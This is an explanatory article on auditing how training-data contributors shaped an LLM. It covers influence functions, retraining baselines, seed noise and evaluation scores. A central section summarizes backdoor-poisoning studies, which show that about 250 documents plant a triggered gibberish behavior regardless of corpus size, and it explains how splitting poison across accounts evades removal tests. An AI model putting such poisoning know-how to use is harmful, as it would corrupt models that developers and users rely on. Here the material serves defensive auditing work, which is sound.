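# Auditing how much each contributor shaped a trained model

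## Why a contributor's share of the data does not show its effect

Researchers in training-data attribution estimate how particular training examples affected what a model does. Interest in the field has grown with large language models (LLMs), which write text by predicting it one small piece at a time, because thousands of parties supply the training text for one such model. These parties include news sites, forums, encyclopedias, code repositories, data vendors and paid annotators. An auditor who wants to know how each party affected the model has to treat that party's examples as a group. A contributor is any person, organization, website or account whose training examples form one such group. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that most of the literature scores single examples, while some studies score groups of examples or whole domains of text.

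Suppose a retailer has trained a customer assistant that answers well, except that it replies with nonsense whenever a question names one discontinued kettle. An auditor receives the model, the training data and a ledger showing how much text each of 40,000 contributors supplied, and has to determine whose data caused the fault. The contributor responsible may have a share that rounds to zero, so the auditor could overlook it by taking the natural first step of sorting the ledger by size and starting with the largest contributor, a web archive that supplied 9 percent of the text.

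### How a contributor's data enters the model

A language model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. A 13-billion-parameter model has 13 billion of them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The loss on an example measures how badly those predictions went: it is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually followed. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$, then training on $n$ examples is a search for parameters that make the average loss small:

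$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

Training uses gradients to adjust a model's parameters. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. The learning rate controls the size of the shift. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous corpus, mostly text from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

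Sort the examples by contributor and the formula splits up. If contributor $k$ supplied $n_k$ of the $n$ examples, its share is $p_k = n_k/n$, and with $L_k$ for the average loss on its examples,

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k p_k\,L_k(\theta)$$

A contributor's share of the data is the weight on that contributor's part of the loss. The effect of the contributor's data on a given behavior also depends on the gradient of $L_k$, and on whether everyone else's gradients push the same parameters the same way, the opposite way, or hardly at all. A newspaper with 5 percent of the corpus adds little to the model's grammar, because the other 95 percent would have supplied nearly all of it anyway. But a hobby site with a thousandth of a percent may be the only place where some phrase occurs, and then no other text corrects what the model learns about that phrase.

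### A cap before training, a measurement after it

Developers can act on shares before training starts. For example, they can cap each contributor at 1 percent of the tokens, and anyone with the ledger can check that they kept to the cap. Neither step requires a model or a theory of how the data will affect one.

Realized influence, unlike a share of the data, is how much a contributor's data changed a stated behavior of the trained model, compared with training without it. It does not exist until the model has been trained, and it depends on the behavior being examined. A forum's share of the data is a single number, but the forum may have a large influence on the model's slang and none on its arithmetic. Realized influence also depends on a comparison with a counterfactual model, which the same training procedure would have produced from different data and which usually nobody has built.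 Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) frames the question for a single example as how adding another copy of it to the training data would change the model's parameters, and therefore its outputs. Retraining would give the reference answer, but it takes too much compute to repeat for every contributor on a long list.

A cap on the weight $p_k$ limits a contributor's actual influence only if a small weight guarantees a small effect. In at least one well-documented case, a small weight did not keep the effect small.

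### The near-constant poisoning study

The case comes from research on poisoning, in which someone inserts training examples to give a model a particular unwanted behavior. According to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, researchers had generally assumed that a poisoner must control a certain percentage of the data. Under that assumption, caps on each contributor's share work, and work better as corpora grow, because even 0.1% of a large corpus is an implausible amount of text for one person to plant.

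Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models had proportionally more training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, which varied the corpus size for the same model size. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models trained on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

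The behavior was a backdoor, meaning that it appeared only when the input contained a certain trigger phrase. A successfully poisoned model produced gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise. The team chose this behavior partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. They had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the phrase, and measured how much the phrase raised the output's perplexity, which is higher for more random text. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

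The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 and 500, with rises above 200 by the end of training. Reading over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest. If anything, the effect in the 250-document runs was smaller where the documents' share of the data was larger. In the charts that Anthropic published with its own account of the study, the 600-million-parameter model, where that share was largest, ended at a rise of about 240, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. Three runs per setting are too few to conclude much from that difference. The runs on half-size and double-size corpora are better evidence because only the amount of clean text changed. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whichever corpus it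 trained on.

The team then tested other behaviors and another stage of training. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on data poisoned to make it switch from English to German, with poisoned shares from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on, not on their share of the data. In fine-tuning, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on GPT-3.5-turbo, a hundredfold increase in clean data (from 1,000 to 100,000 examples) made little difference to the number of poisoned examples an attack needed. That number is near-constant rather than constant, because in the team's fitted curves for fine-tuning it grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. They warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

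The researchers tested only a narrow set of simple backdoors, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They leave open whether more complex behaviors need more documents, and Anthropic adds that earlier researchers found behaviors such as inserting faulty code harder to plant than gibberish. They also did not establish that a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic fine-tuning. In their small test on the Pythia model, fine-tuning directed against the planted behavior removed nearly all of it.

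The finding that count matters more than share is better established than its explanation, but the way models are trained makes it less surprising. A pretraining run typically passes over each document once, in one batch. How much the document changes the model at that moment depends on the batch size and the learning rate, and adding a billion documents elsewhere in the corpus does not reduce that change. The extra text can still undo the change later, and Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly under further clean training. But text that never contains the trigger phrase has little effect on how the model responds to that phrase. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, which would explain why more poisoned documents were needed when many were packed into each batch.

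Larger models may also learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2025) compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behavior faster from minimal exposure. This faster learning could offset any dilution from the extra clean text.

### What a proportional cap would have done

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. Set against corpora of 20 tokens per parameter, the same 250 documents look like this:

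| Model size | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents that a 0.01% cap would admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 710 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 2,400 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 8,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 15,500 |

Even a strict cap of one ten-thousandth of the corpus per contributor would not block the attack at any of the model sizes tested. The margin also grows with the corpus, and at 13 billion parameters the cap would allow about 60 times as many documents as the attack needed. To exclude 250 documents at that size, the developer would have to hold every contributor below 0.00016 percent, which would mean discarding nearly all of Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes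 up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. The comparison is rough because that figure is a share of documents, not tokens, but the gap of about four hundredfold is wide enough to allow for the difference.

A cap of 100 documents per contributor would have stopped this attack, provided that the attacker kept to one account. But nobody knows the right cap in advance, because the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training run as much as on the data. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments on language switching, lowering the learning rate raised the number needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90, with the same model and the same behavior.

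### Where share does matter

It would be wrong to conclude that shares are irrelevant. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at a broad effect, the general loss of quality on clean text when part of the pretraining data is corrupt. With $\varepsilon$ for the corrupt share and $\Delta$ for the relative rise in perplexity against a matched clean model, their runs fit

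$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where the exponent $a$ is not a whole number and drifts with model size and training time. Here the share is exactly the right variable. They used larger shares than backdoor researchers do, and they measured no backdoors, so nothing in their result conflicts with the 250 documents.

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The preference grew with the planted share of tokens. At a fixed share, its strength in the pretrained models was roughly the same across sizes, although the larger models were trained on far more planted text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the total amount of planted text matters. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed more of the preference from the larger models. About 40 percent of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and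 under 15 percent remained at 709 million.

Broad behaviors are not the only ones that follow the share rather than the count, because memorization of a single password can too. *Hubble* (2025) is a suite of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, whose developers inserted sensitive text into some of the training corpora. When a password appeared only once, a model memorized it better if the training corpus was smaller.

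The number of documents does not settle the question for more complex behaviors either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more complex planted behavior outlasted fine-tuning in models of up to 4 billion parameters when poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the corpus. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the behavior became very weak. All their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the corpus fell together, and the experiment cannot separate the two. An auditor does not know beforehand which of these patterns an unfamiliar behavior will follow, and so has to measure the contributor's effect.

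Even for contributors who are not attackers, a small share of the data does not prove a small effect. Gradients do not depend on intent, so a few hundred unusual documents that agree with one another could have the same result by accident. This does not imply that small contributors generally have large effects, because the 250 documents all reinforced a single narrow association, and most people's writing does not do that.

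## Stating the question and the reference answer

The retailer's auditor picks one contributor from the ledger, a small review site, and asks two engineers how much it influenced the nonsense about the kettle. The first engineer deletes the site's pages, retrains the assistant from scratch and counts how often the new model still replies with nonsense. The second trains the finished model for one more step on the site's pages and measures how much less likely the correct reply has become. The site could rank near the top of one engineer's list of suspects and near the bottom of the other's even if neither made a mistake, because they measured different things.

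Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, give a definition that brings such differences into the open. In their account an influence question has three parts, $\mathcal{S}=(B,\mathcal{P},\mathcal{T})$. The behavior measure $B(q;\theta)$ is the number that stands for the behavior, for a model with parameters $\theta$ on a query $q$ (the prompt, or prompt and answer, on which the auditor tests it). The intervention $\mathcal{P}_k$ is a change to training example $k$, such as removing it or giving it more weight. The counterfactual training process $\mathcal{T}$ turns that change into a different model, for instance by retraining from scratch or by taking a single gradient step. The influence of example $k$ is then

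$$I_{\mathcal{S}}(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}})-B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ are the parameters of the actual model, and $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ are the parameters that $\mathcal{T}$ produces under the intervention. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in training or measurement. Li and colleagues use $k$ for a single example, but the same formula works if $k$ is a contributor and $\mathcal{P}_k$ removes everything that contributor supplied.

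Under this formula, data that supported a behavior have a negative influence when the intervention is removal, because $B$ falls without them. Realized influence uses the opposite sign, because it subtracts the result for the model without the data from the result for the model with them.

### Exact answers that disagree

When two attribution methods rank the same examples differently, researchers usually blame approximation. To rule out this explanation, Li and colleagues used a logistic regression that sorts FashionMNIST's small pictures of clothing into categories. Its loss has a single lowest point, and the model is simple enough to solve almost exactly. They trained it on 20,000 pictures, ranked 1,000 candidate training examples by influence for each of 1,000 queries, and changed one part of the question at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that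 two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior measure | Loss on the query, soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behavior measure | Loss on the query, hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behavior measure | Loss on the query, logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal, slight upweighting ($10^{-5}$) | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal, heavy upweighting ($10^{-1}$) | 0.771 |
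| Training process | One gradient step, five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One gradient step, re-optimizing fully | 0.043 |

A logit is the raw score a model gives an option before converting scores into probabilities. The hard margin is the right option's logit minus the highest logit among the other options. Switching from loss to logit reversed the order of about 30 percent of pairs. Agreement between one gradient step and full re-optimization was barely better than chance, although the re-optimized figures came from a slightly damped formula and so were not quite exact.

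The soft margin agreed perfectly because it is the loss on a different scale, and Li and colleagues prove that this rescaling cannot change a ranking. Their proof covers one query and one counterfactual model per candidate. An auditor who averages over several kettle questions or several retrainings loses the guarantee, because averaging the rescaled losses is not the same as rescaling the average loss.

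The same comparison on a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, gave a similar pattern for behavior measures (0.501 for loss against logit) and training processes (0.058 for one step against re-optimization). For interventions, the agreement was near zero at both reported strengths. This result is harder to interpret. The signs of the two influences matched for only 5 to 11 percent of candidates, far below chance. A likely reason is that the network had not fully settled, so re-optimizing it after any change moved it in a common direction.

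Approximation error is a separate problem that arises only after the question is fixed. Li and colleagues compared a straight-line estimate of a gradient step's effect with the step's actual effect. As the step grew, the two agreed less when the behavior measure was the loss or the hard margin, but still agreed closely when it was the logit, which is linear in the parameters in this model. An auditor with two conflicting lists of suspects should therefore first check whether the methods share a behavior measure, an intervention and a training process. If they do, at least one list is wrong, though the conflict alone does not show which.

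In the kettle example, the retailer cares about the share of replies that are nonsense. Most attribution methods require a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, so researchers use a loss or a logit instead. The choice of substitute can determine the result. When Li and colleagues traced a planted backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model, one method found most of the poisoned examples with one behavior measure and did no better than chance with another.

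The other two parts leave room for choice even when everyone agrees on "remove the data and retrain". Removing the web archive that supplied 9 percent of the text leaves a smaller corpus. The auditor can train for fewer steps, repeat some of the remaining text, or add new text, and each option gives a different comparison. The choice hardly matters for a contributor who supplied a ten-thousandth of the corpus. The auditor must also decide what else would have been different without the data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with systems whose behavior affects the data they receive later, where removing one item changes everything that arrives after it. If the retailer retrains its assistant every month on conversations with customers, the auditor must say whether the comparison keeps the old conversations or replaces them with those a different assistant would have had.

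### Who counts as one contributor

The auditor also has to assign every training example $i$ to one contributor $c(i)$, so that contributor $k$'s data are the set $\mathcal{D}_k$ of examples with $c(i)=k$. This takes judgment, because a newspaper article that reached the corpus through a web archive has an author, a publisher and a collector. An auditor will assign the article to the archive to find out which supplier to drop, but to the newspaper to find out whose writing shaped the model.

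Duplicates make the choice matter more. Suppose the newspaper and the archive both supplied the same article, and either copy would have been enough to teach the model a certain phrase. The model would still learn the phrase if either contributor were removed, but not if both were. Each contributor's influence is then close to zero by the strict definition. Shapley values, which average a contributor's effect over many possible sets of other contributors, would divide the credit between them. Deduplication hides this problem without solving it. If the developer's software kept the archive's copy and discarded the newspaper's, the archive gets all the credit in the ledger, even though the software would have kept the newspaper's copy if the archive had never taken part. Measuring a contributor's influence accurately therefore requires removing its data from the raw collection and running the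 deduplication again.

A party can create this redundancy deliberately by dividing its data among several accounts. If someone spreads 500 poisoned documents evenly over ten accounts, removing any one account leaves 450, well above the 250 that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, so each account appears harmless. The auditor has to link the accounts before measuring anything, using registration details, payment records, upload times or near-identical text. But an auditor who links too freely, for example by treating every blog on one hosting platform as a single contributor, may well find the effect and still have a million possible sources.

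None of this is possible afterwards unless the developer kept records during training. At a minimum, the records need an identifier for each example that survives processing, along with the example's source, the account that submitted it and the date. For duplicates, they need to list every source that held the text, including those whose copies the software discarded. They also need to show which documents were filtered out, because those documents had no direct effect on the model, even if the supplier charged for them. To train again under the same conditions, the auditor also needs the code, the settings, the random seeds, the order in which examples entered the batches and the number of times each example was used. Saved copies of the model from intermediate points in training take up a lot of storage, but some attribution methods require them.

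### Training again without one contributor

With the contributor defined, the reference answer is leave-one-contributor-out retraining. The auditor trains a model on everything, trains another on everything except $\mathcal{D}_k$ by the same procedure, and compares them on the behavior measure. Training involves chance. A random seed typically sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the data, so two runs on identical data give different models. Writing $\xi$ for the seed, the quantity to estimate is

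$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[B(q;\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi))\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[B(q;\theta(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{D}_k,\xi))\right]$$

A single pair of runs can be badly misleading. Take the review site again, with the loss on the correct kettle reply as the behavior measure and these invented results from four seeds:

| Seed | All data | Without the site | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
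| 1 | 2.31 | 2.39 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 2.22 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.60 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.47 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 2.50 | 2.42 | 0.08 |

On average the site raised the loss by 0.08, which would make it slightly harmful. But the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.16 in each column, twice the effect, and the site lowered the loss in two of the four pairs. The standard error of the mean difference is about 0.11, so the site could be harmful, harmless or mildly helpful. To bring the standard error down to 0.04, half the apparent effect, the auditor would need about 32 runs with the site and 32 without. Measuring an effect half as large to the same relative precision would take four times as many. The auditor can reuse the runs with all the data for every contributor, but repeating the other 32 for each of the 40,000 names on the ledger would take 1.28 million training runs.

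Real training runs show noise on this scale. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed. The spread between runs was roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions, and it exceeded some of the differences the team had been reporting between training recipes. Randomness in training also changes attribution scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common methods selected inconsistent sets of influential examples when only the data order changed.

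Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared seed noise with the effect of the data. They trained models on many random halves of a training set, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, and divided the variance between seeds by the variance between halves. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It was 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2, two language models each fine-tuned from a fixed pretrained checkpoint. Starting every run from the same checkpoint probably accounts for part of the difference. An auditor will usually face higher ratios than these, because two random halves differ in many examples, while the corpora with and without one small contributor are almost the same.

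Using the same seed for both runs in a pair helps somewhat. Vary and colleagues explain that, in their GPT-2 runs, a seed can have an effect common to all training sets, which cancels when the runs are compared, and another that depends on the training set and remains in the comparison.

Contributors with outsized effects are the easiest to confirm by retraining without them. A jump in perplexity as large as the one Souly and colleagues measured after their trigger phrase would stand out from seed noise within a handful of runs. Most of the effort goes into choosing which few contributors to test.

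### The result as a distribution over runs

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that the definition of influence should include the randomness of training. On their view, a dataset determines a probability distribution over models, and each training run draws one model from it. The behavior measure therefore has a distribution too. They define an example's influence as the difference between that distribution and the one that training without the example would produce.

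There are several ways to measure such a difference. The $\Delta_k$ above is the change in the mean. The change in variance captures data that make the outcome of training more or less predictable. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other, so it responds to any change of shape. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the mean most, but removing a different example had the largest Wasserstein effect. Removing that second example shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted which examples to remove to reduce the variance, and the variance fell when they retrained without those examples.

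In the kettle example, a contributor whose pages cause the nonsense in one run out of ten has a small mean effect, so an auditor who looks only at averages may dismiss it. The distribution across runs describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but the retailer owns one model from one run. If a contributor raises the chance of a fault from 0 to 10 percent, that is strong evidence that it caused the fault in a model that has it. If the chance rises only from 10 to 12 percent, the fault would probably have appeared anyway.

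The same view changes how to read the well-known criticism that attribution scores fail to predict the result of removing a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues answer that a low correlation is expected when the true effect is tiny and the retrained models are noisy, even if the method predicts the distribution well. They are right that such a test cannot show that a method fails, but for the same reason it cannot show that one works until someone does enough retraining runs.

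### The linear datamodeling score

Because single removals are noisy, researchers mostly test attribution methods on larger changes to the data. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. It takes a method's scores $\tau_i$ for all training examples on one query and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of it, often half.
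2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record the average behavior measure $\bar f(S_j)$.
3. Predict the outcome for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it, $g(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by outcome, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks.

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho_{\text{rank}}\big(\{g(S_j)\},\{\bar f(S_j)\}\big)$$

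The final score is the average over many queries. A value of 1 means the method ordered the subsets correctly every time, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the outcomes. According to Park and colleagues, computing the score requires training 100 to 500 models. Using several seeds per subset multiplies that number. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, with repeated training runs on each.

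Seed noise lowers the score even for a perfect method. For ordinary correlation, Vary and colleagues give the relation

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without training noise, $\lambda$ the noise ratio described above and $R$ the number of seeds per subset. At the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, a method that deserves 1.0 would get about 0.48 with one seed and 0.77 with five. At the GPT-2 ratio of 0.39 it would get 0.85 and 0.96. Scores from different tasks are therefore not comparable unless someone has corrected for this. Vary and colleagues do so by estimating the noise from as few as two seeds per subset, and they reproduced the usual five-seed score with between a half and a fifth of the retraining.

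When a model is too large to retrain even a hundred times, researchers use substitutes for retraining. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, includes synthetic facts for checking whether a method retrieves the training text that implies an answer. *LoRIF* (2026) briefly trains the model further on the few examples that a method ranks highest. On a small GPT-2 model, the results of this test rose and fell with the LDS for every method tested except one based on similarity. This is encouraging, but the model is tiny by current standards.

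The LDS depends only on ranks, so multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, the match between the size of a score and the size of the actual effect. A method with a high LDS can still be wrong by any factor about how much a contributor raised the rate of nonsense. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about rank correlation in general, and its experiments use numerical error instead to evaluate predicted removal effects.

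The random subsets are a more serious limitation for contributors. A random half of the corpus contains about half of everyone's data. If an attacker supplied 500 poisoned documents, a typical subset would hold 250 of them, give or take 11. If that many are still enough to implant the backdoor, as they were for Souly and colleagues, nearly every retrained model would have it. The models would then hardly differ in the behavior under audit, and any remaining differences would have little to do with the attacker. A method could give all 500 documents a score of zero and lose almost nothing on the LDS, although removing them together would remove the backdoor.

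A better test for an audit removes data that belong together. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) does this for regression models, where retraining takes little compute. It removes clusters of similar examples and sets drawn from the highest-ranked examples, as well as random subsets. With good provenance records, an auditor can also draw the random subsets by contributor, so that each party's data are either all included or all removed. Each contributor is then missing from about half of the retrained models, and all of an attacker's linked accounts are removed together.

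## Estimating influence from the finished model's gradients

The auditor cannot train the model 1.28 million times, but can compute the finished model's gradients. An influence function uses those gradients to predict how the model would have differed if one training example had carried slightly more or less weight. Statisticians have used the technique since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

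### The derivation

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from a model whose training has reached the parameters $\theta^\star$ with the lowest average loss $L(\theta)$. They give one training example $z_m$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$ and work out where the lowest point moves:

$$\theta^\star(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z_m;\theta)$$

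With $\varepsilon=1/n$ the example counts twice, and with $\varepsilon=-1/n$ it drops out. The gradient is zero at the lowest point, so for every small $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla L(\theta^\star(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_m;\theta^\star(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla \ell(z_m;\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_m;\theta^\star)$$

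$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, and its inverse converts a gradient into a shift of the parameters. That shift changes the behavior measure $B$ in proportion to $B$'s own gradient, which gives the influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_m)=-\nabla B(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_m;\theta^\star)$$

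A positive score means that extra weight on the example raises $B$. The predicted change in $B$ on removal is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. Realized influence has the opposite sign to that change, so its estimate is $+\mathcal{I}/n$. If $B$ is the loss on the correct kettle reply, an example with a positive score made that reply less likely. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a reply instead, so examples with positive scores support the reply.

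Other papers derive the effect of lowering an example's weight, or leave out the minus sign, and either change reverses the sign of the scores. An auditor using unfamiliar software can check the convention by scoring the query as if it were a training example. Giving a text more weight lowers the loss on that text, so when $B$ is the loss, the score must be negative under the convention used here.

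### Ten numbers and their mean

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the data are nine values of 1 and one value of 11, and the loss on a value $z$ is $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta^\star=2$. Let the behavior measure be $\theta$ itself, which makes its gradient 1. The second derivative of the average loss is also 1. The gradient of the loss on the outlier is $\theta-z=2-11=-9$, and therefore

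$$\mathcal{I}=-(1)(1)^{-1}(-9)=9,\qquad \text{predicted change on removal}=-\frac{9}{10}=-0.9$$

Without the outlier the mean is 1, so the true change is $-1.0$. The estimate falls short because it extends the slope at $\varepsilon=0$ in a straight line to $\varepsilon=-0.1$, while the true mean follows the curve $(2+11\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$. For a mean, the estimate is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so the error would be negligible for one value among thousands.

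Each of the ten values has a 10 percent share. For each 1, the gradient is 1 and the predicted change on removal is $+0.1$, so the outlier has nine times the effect of a value with the same share.

The curvature matters as much as the gradient. If the ten numbers are part of a dataset of 1,000 examples, and the other 990 don't affect $\theta$ because they concern different parameters, the curvature in the direction of $\theta$ is only $10/1000=0.01$, because only ten examples contribute to it. The outlier's influence becomes $9/0.01=900$, and the predicted change on removal is $-900/1000=-0.9$, the same as before, although its share of the data has fallen from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. A hobby site that supplies most of the text using some phrase is in a similar position. The formula can therefore give a large score to a contributor with a tiny share, if the calculation preserves the directions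 of low curvature.

### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation assumes that one set of parameters is best and that training has found it. Neither assumption holds for a large neural network. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data about equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions, which makes the Hessian singular (it has no inverse). Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, to save compute or avoid overfitting, and the curvature there can be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is then undefined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports that the formula's original form also performs poorly in practice.

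Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to five sources:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution from retraining that starts at the finished parameters, and the formula describes only small moves from the finished parameters.
- Researchers add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse. This is called damping, and it holds the new parameters close to the old ones.
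- If the original training stopped early, retraining from the finished parameters also trains the model for longer, which changes it for reasons unrelated to the missing example.
- The formula replaces a curved path with a straight line.
- Software solves the equation for $H^{-1}$ only approximately.

They measured each source on tasks from regression to language modeling. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch in the neural networks. The straight line and the approximate solution added little. Bae and colleagues concluded that the usual calculation accurately answers a question other than the one about retraining. They named the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the sign convention used here, it is

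$$\theta^s(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_i(\theta),f_i(\theta^s)\big)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z_m;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training actually stopped and $f_i(\theta)$ is the model's output on example $i$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far a new output $y$ has moved from the old output $y^s$:

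$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

For the squared loss above, it is simply $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$. In words, the PBRF describes a model that someone adjusts to do worse (or better) on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. The finished model is the exact solution at $\varepsilon=0$, even if its training stopped early. Differentiating as before gives

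$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\varepsilon}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_m;\theta^s)$$

$G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, so adding damping always makes it invertible.

For several image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 training examples one at a time and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change. The rank correlations were:

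| Model | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The near-zero correlations in the first column come from 20 single removals, a kind of test that Mlodozeniec and colleagues criticized because the true effects are so small, so they do not prove that influence functions are useless for predicting retraining. Close agreement with the PBRF does not help an auditor whose reference answer is retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples, and that leaving out the effect of longer training is an advantage. But they found that the error from the straight-line approximation grew sharply as they removed more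 examples at once, which matters for anyone who wants to remove all of a contributor's data.

Grosse and colleagues expect the estimates to miss large reorganizations of a network during training, because the PBRF describes only small changes around the finished model. A backdoor that appears after about 200 poisoned documents but not after 100 may be one such reorganization.

Damping also affects contributors unequally. With $\lambda=0.01$, the predicted change in the ten-number example shrinks from $-0.90$ to $-0.89$. In the version with 1,000 examples, where the curvature is only 0.01, the same damping halves the prediction to $-0.45$. Damping shrinks scores most in the directions that few examples constrain, and a small contributor with an unusual effect is likely to change the model in those directions.

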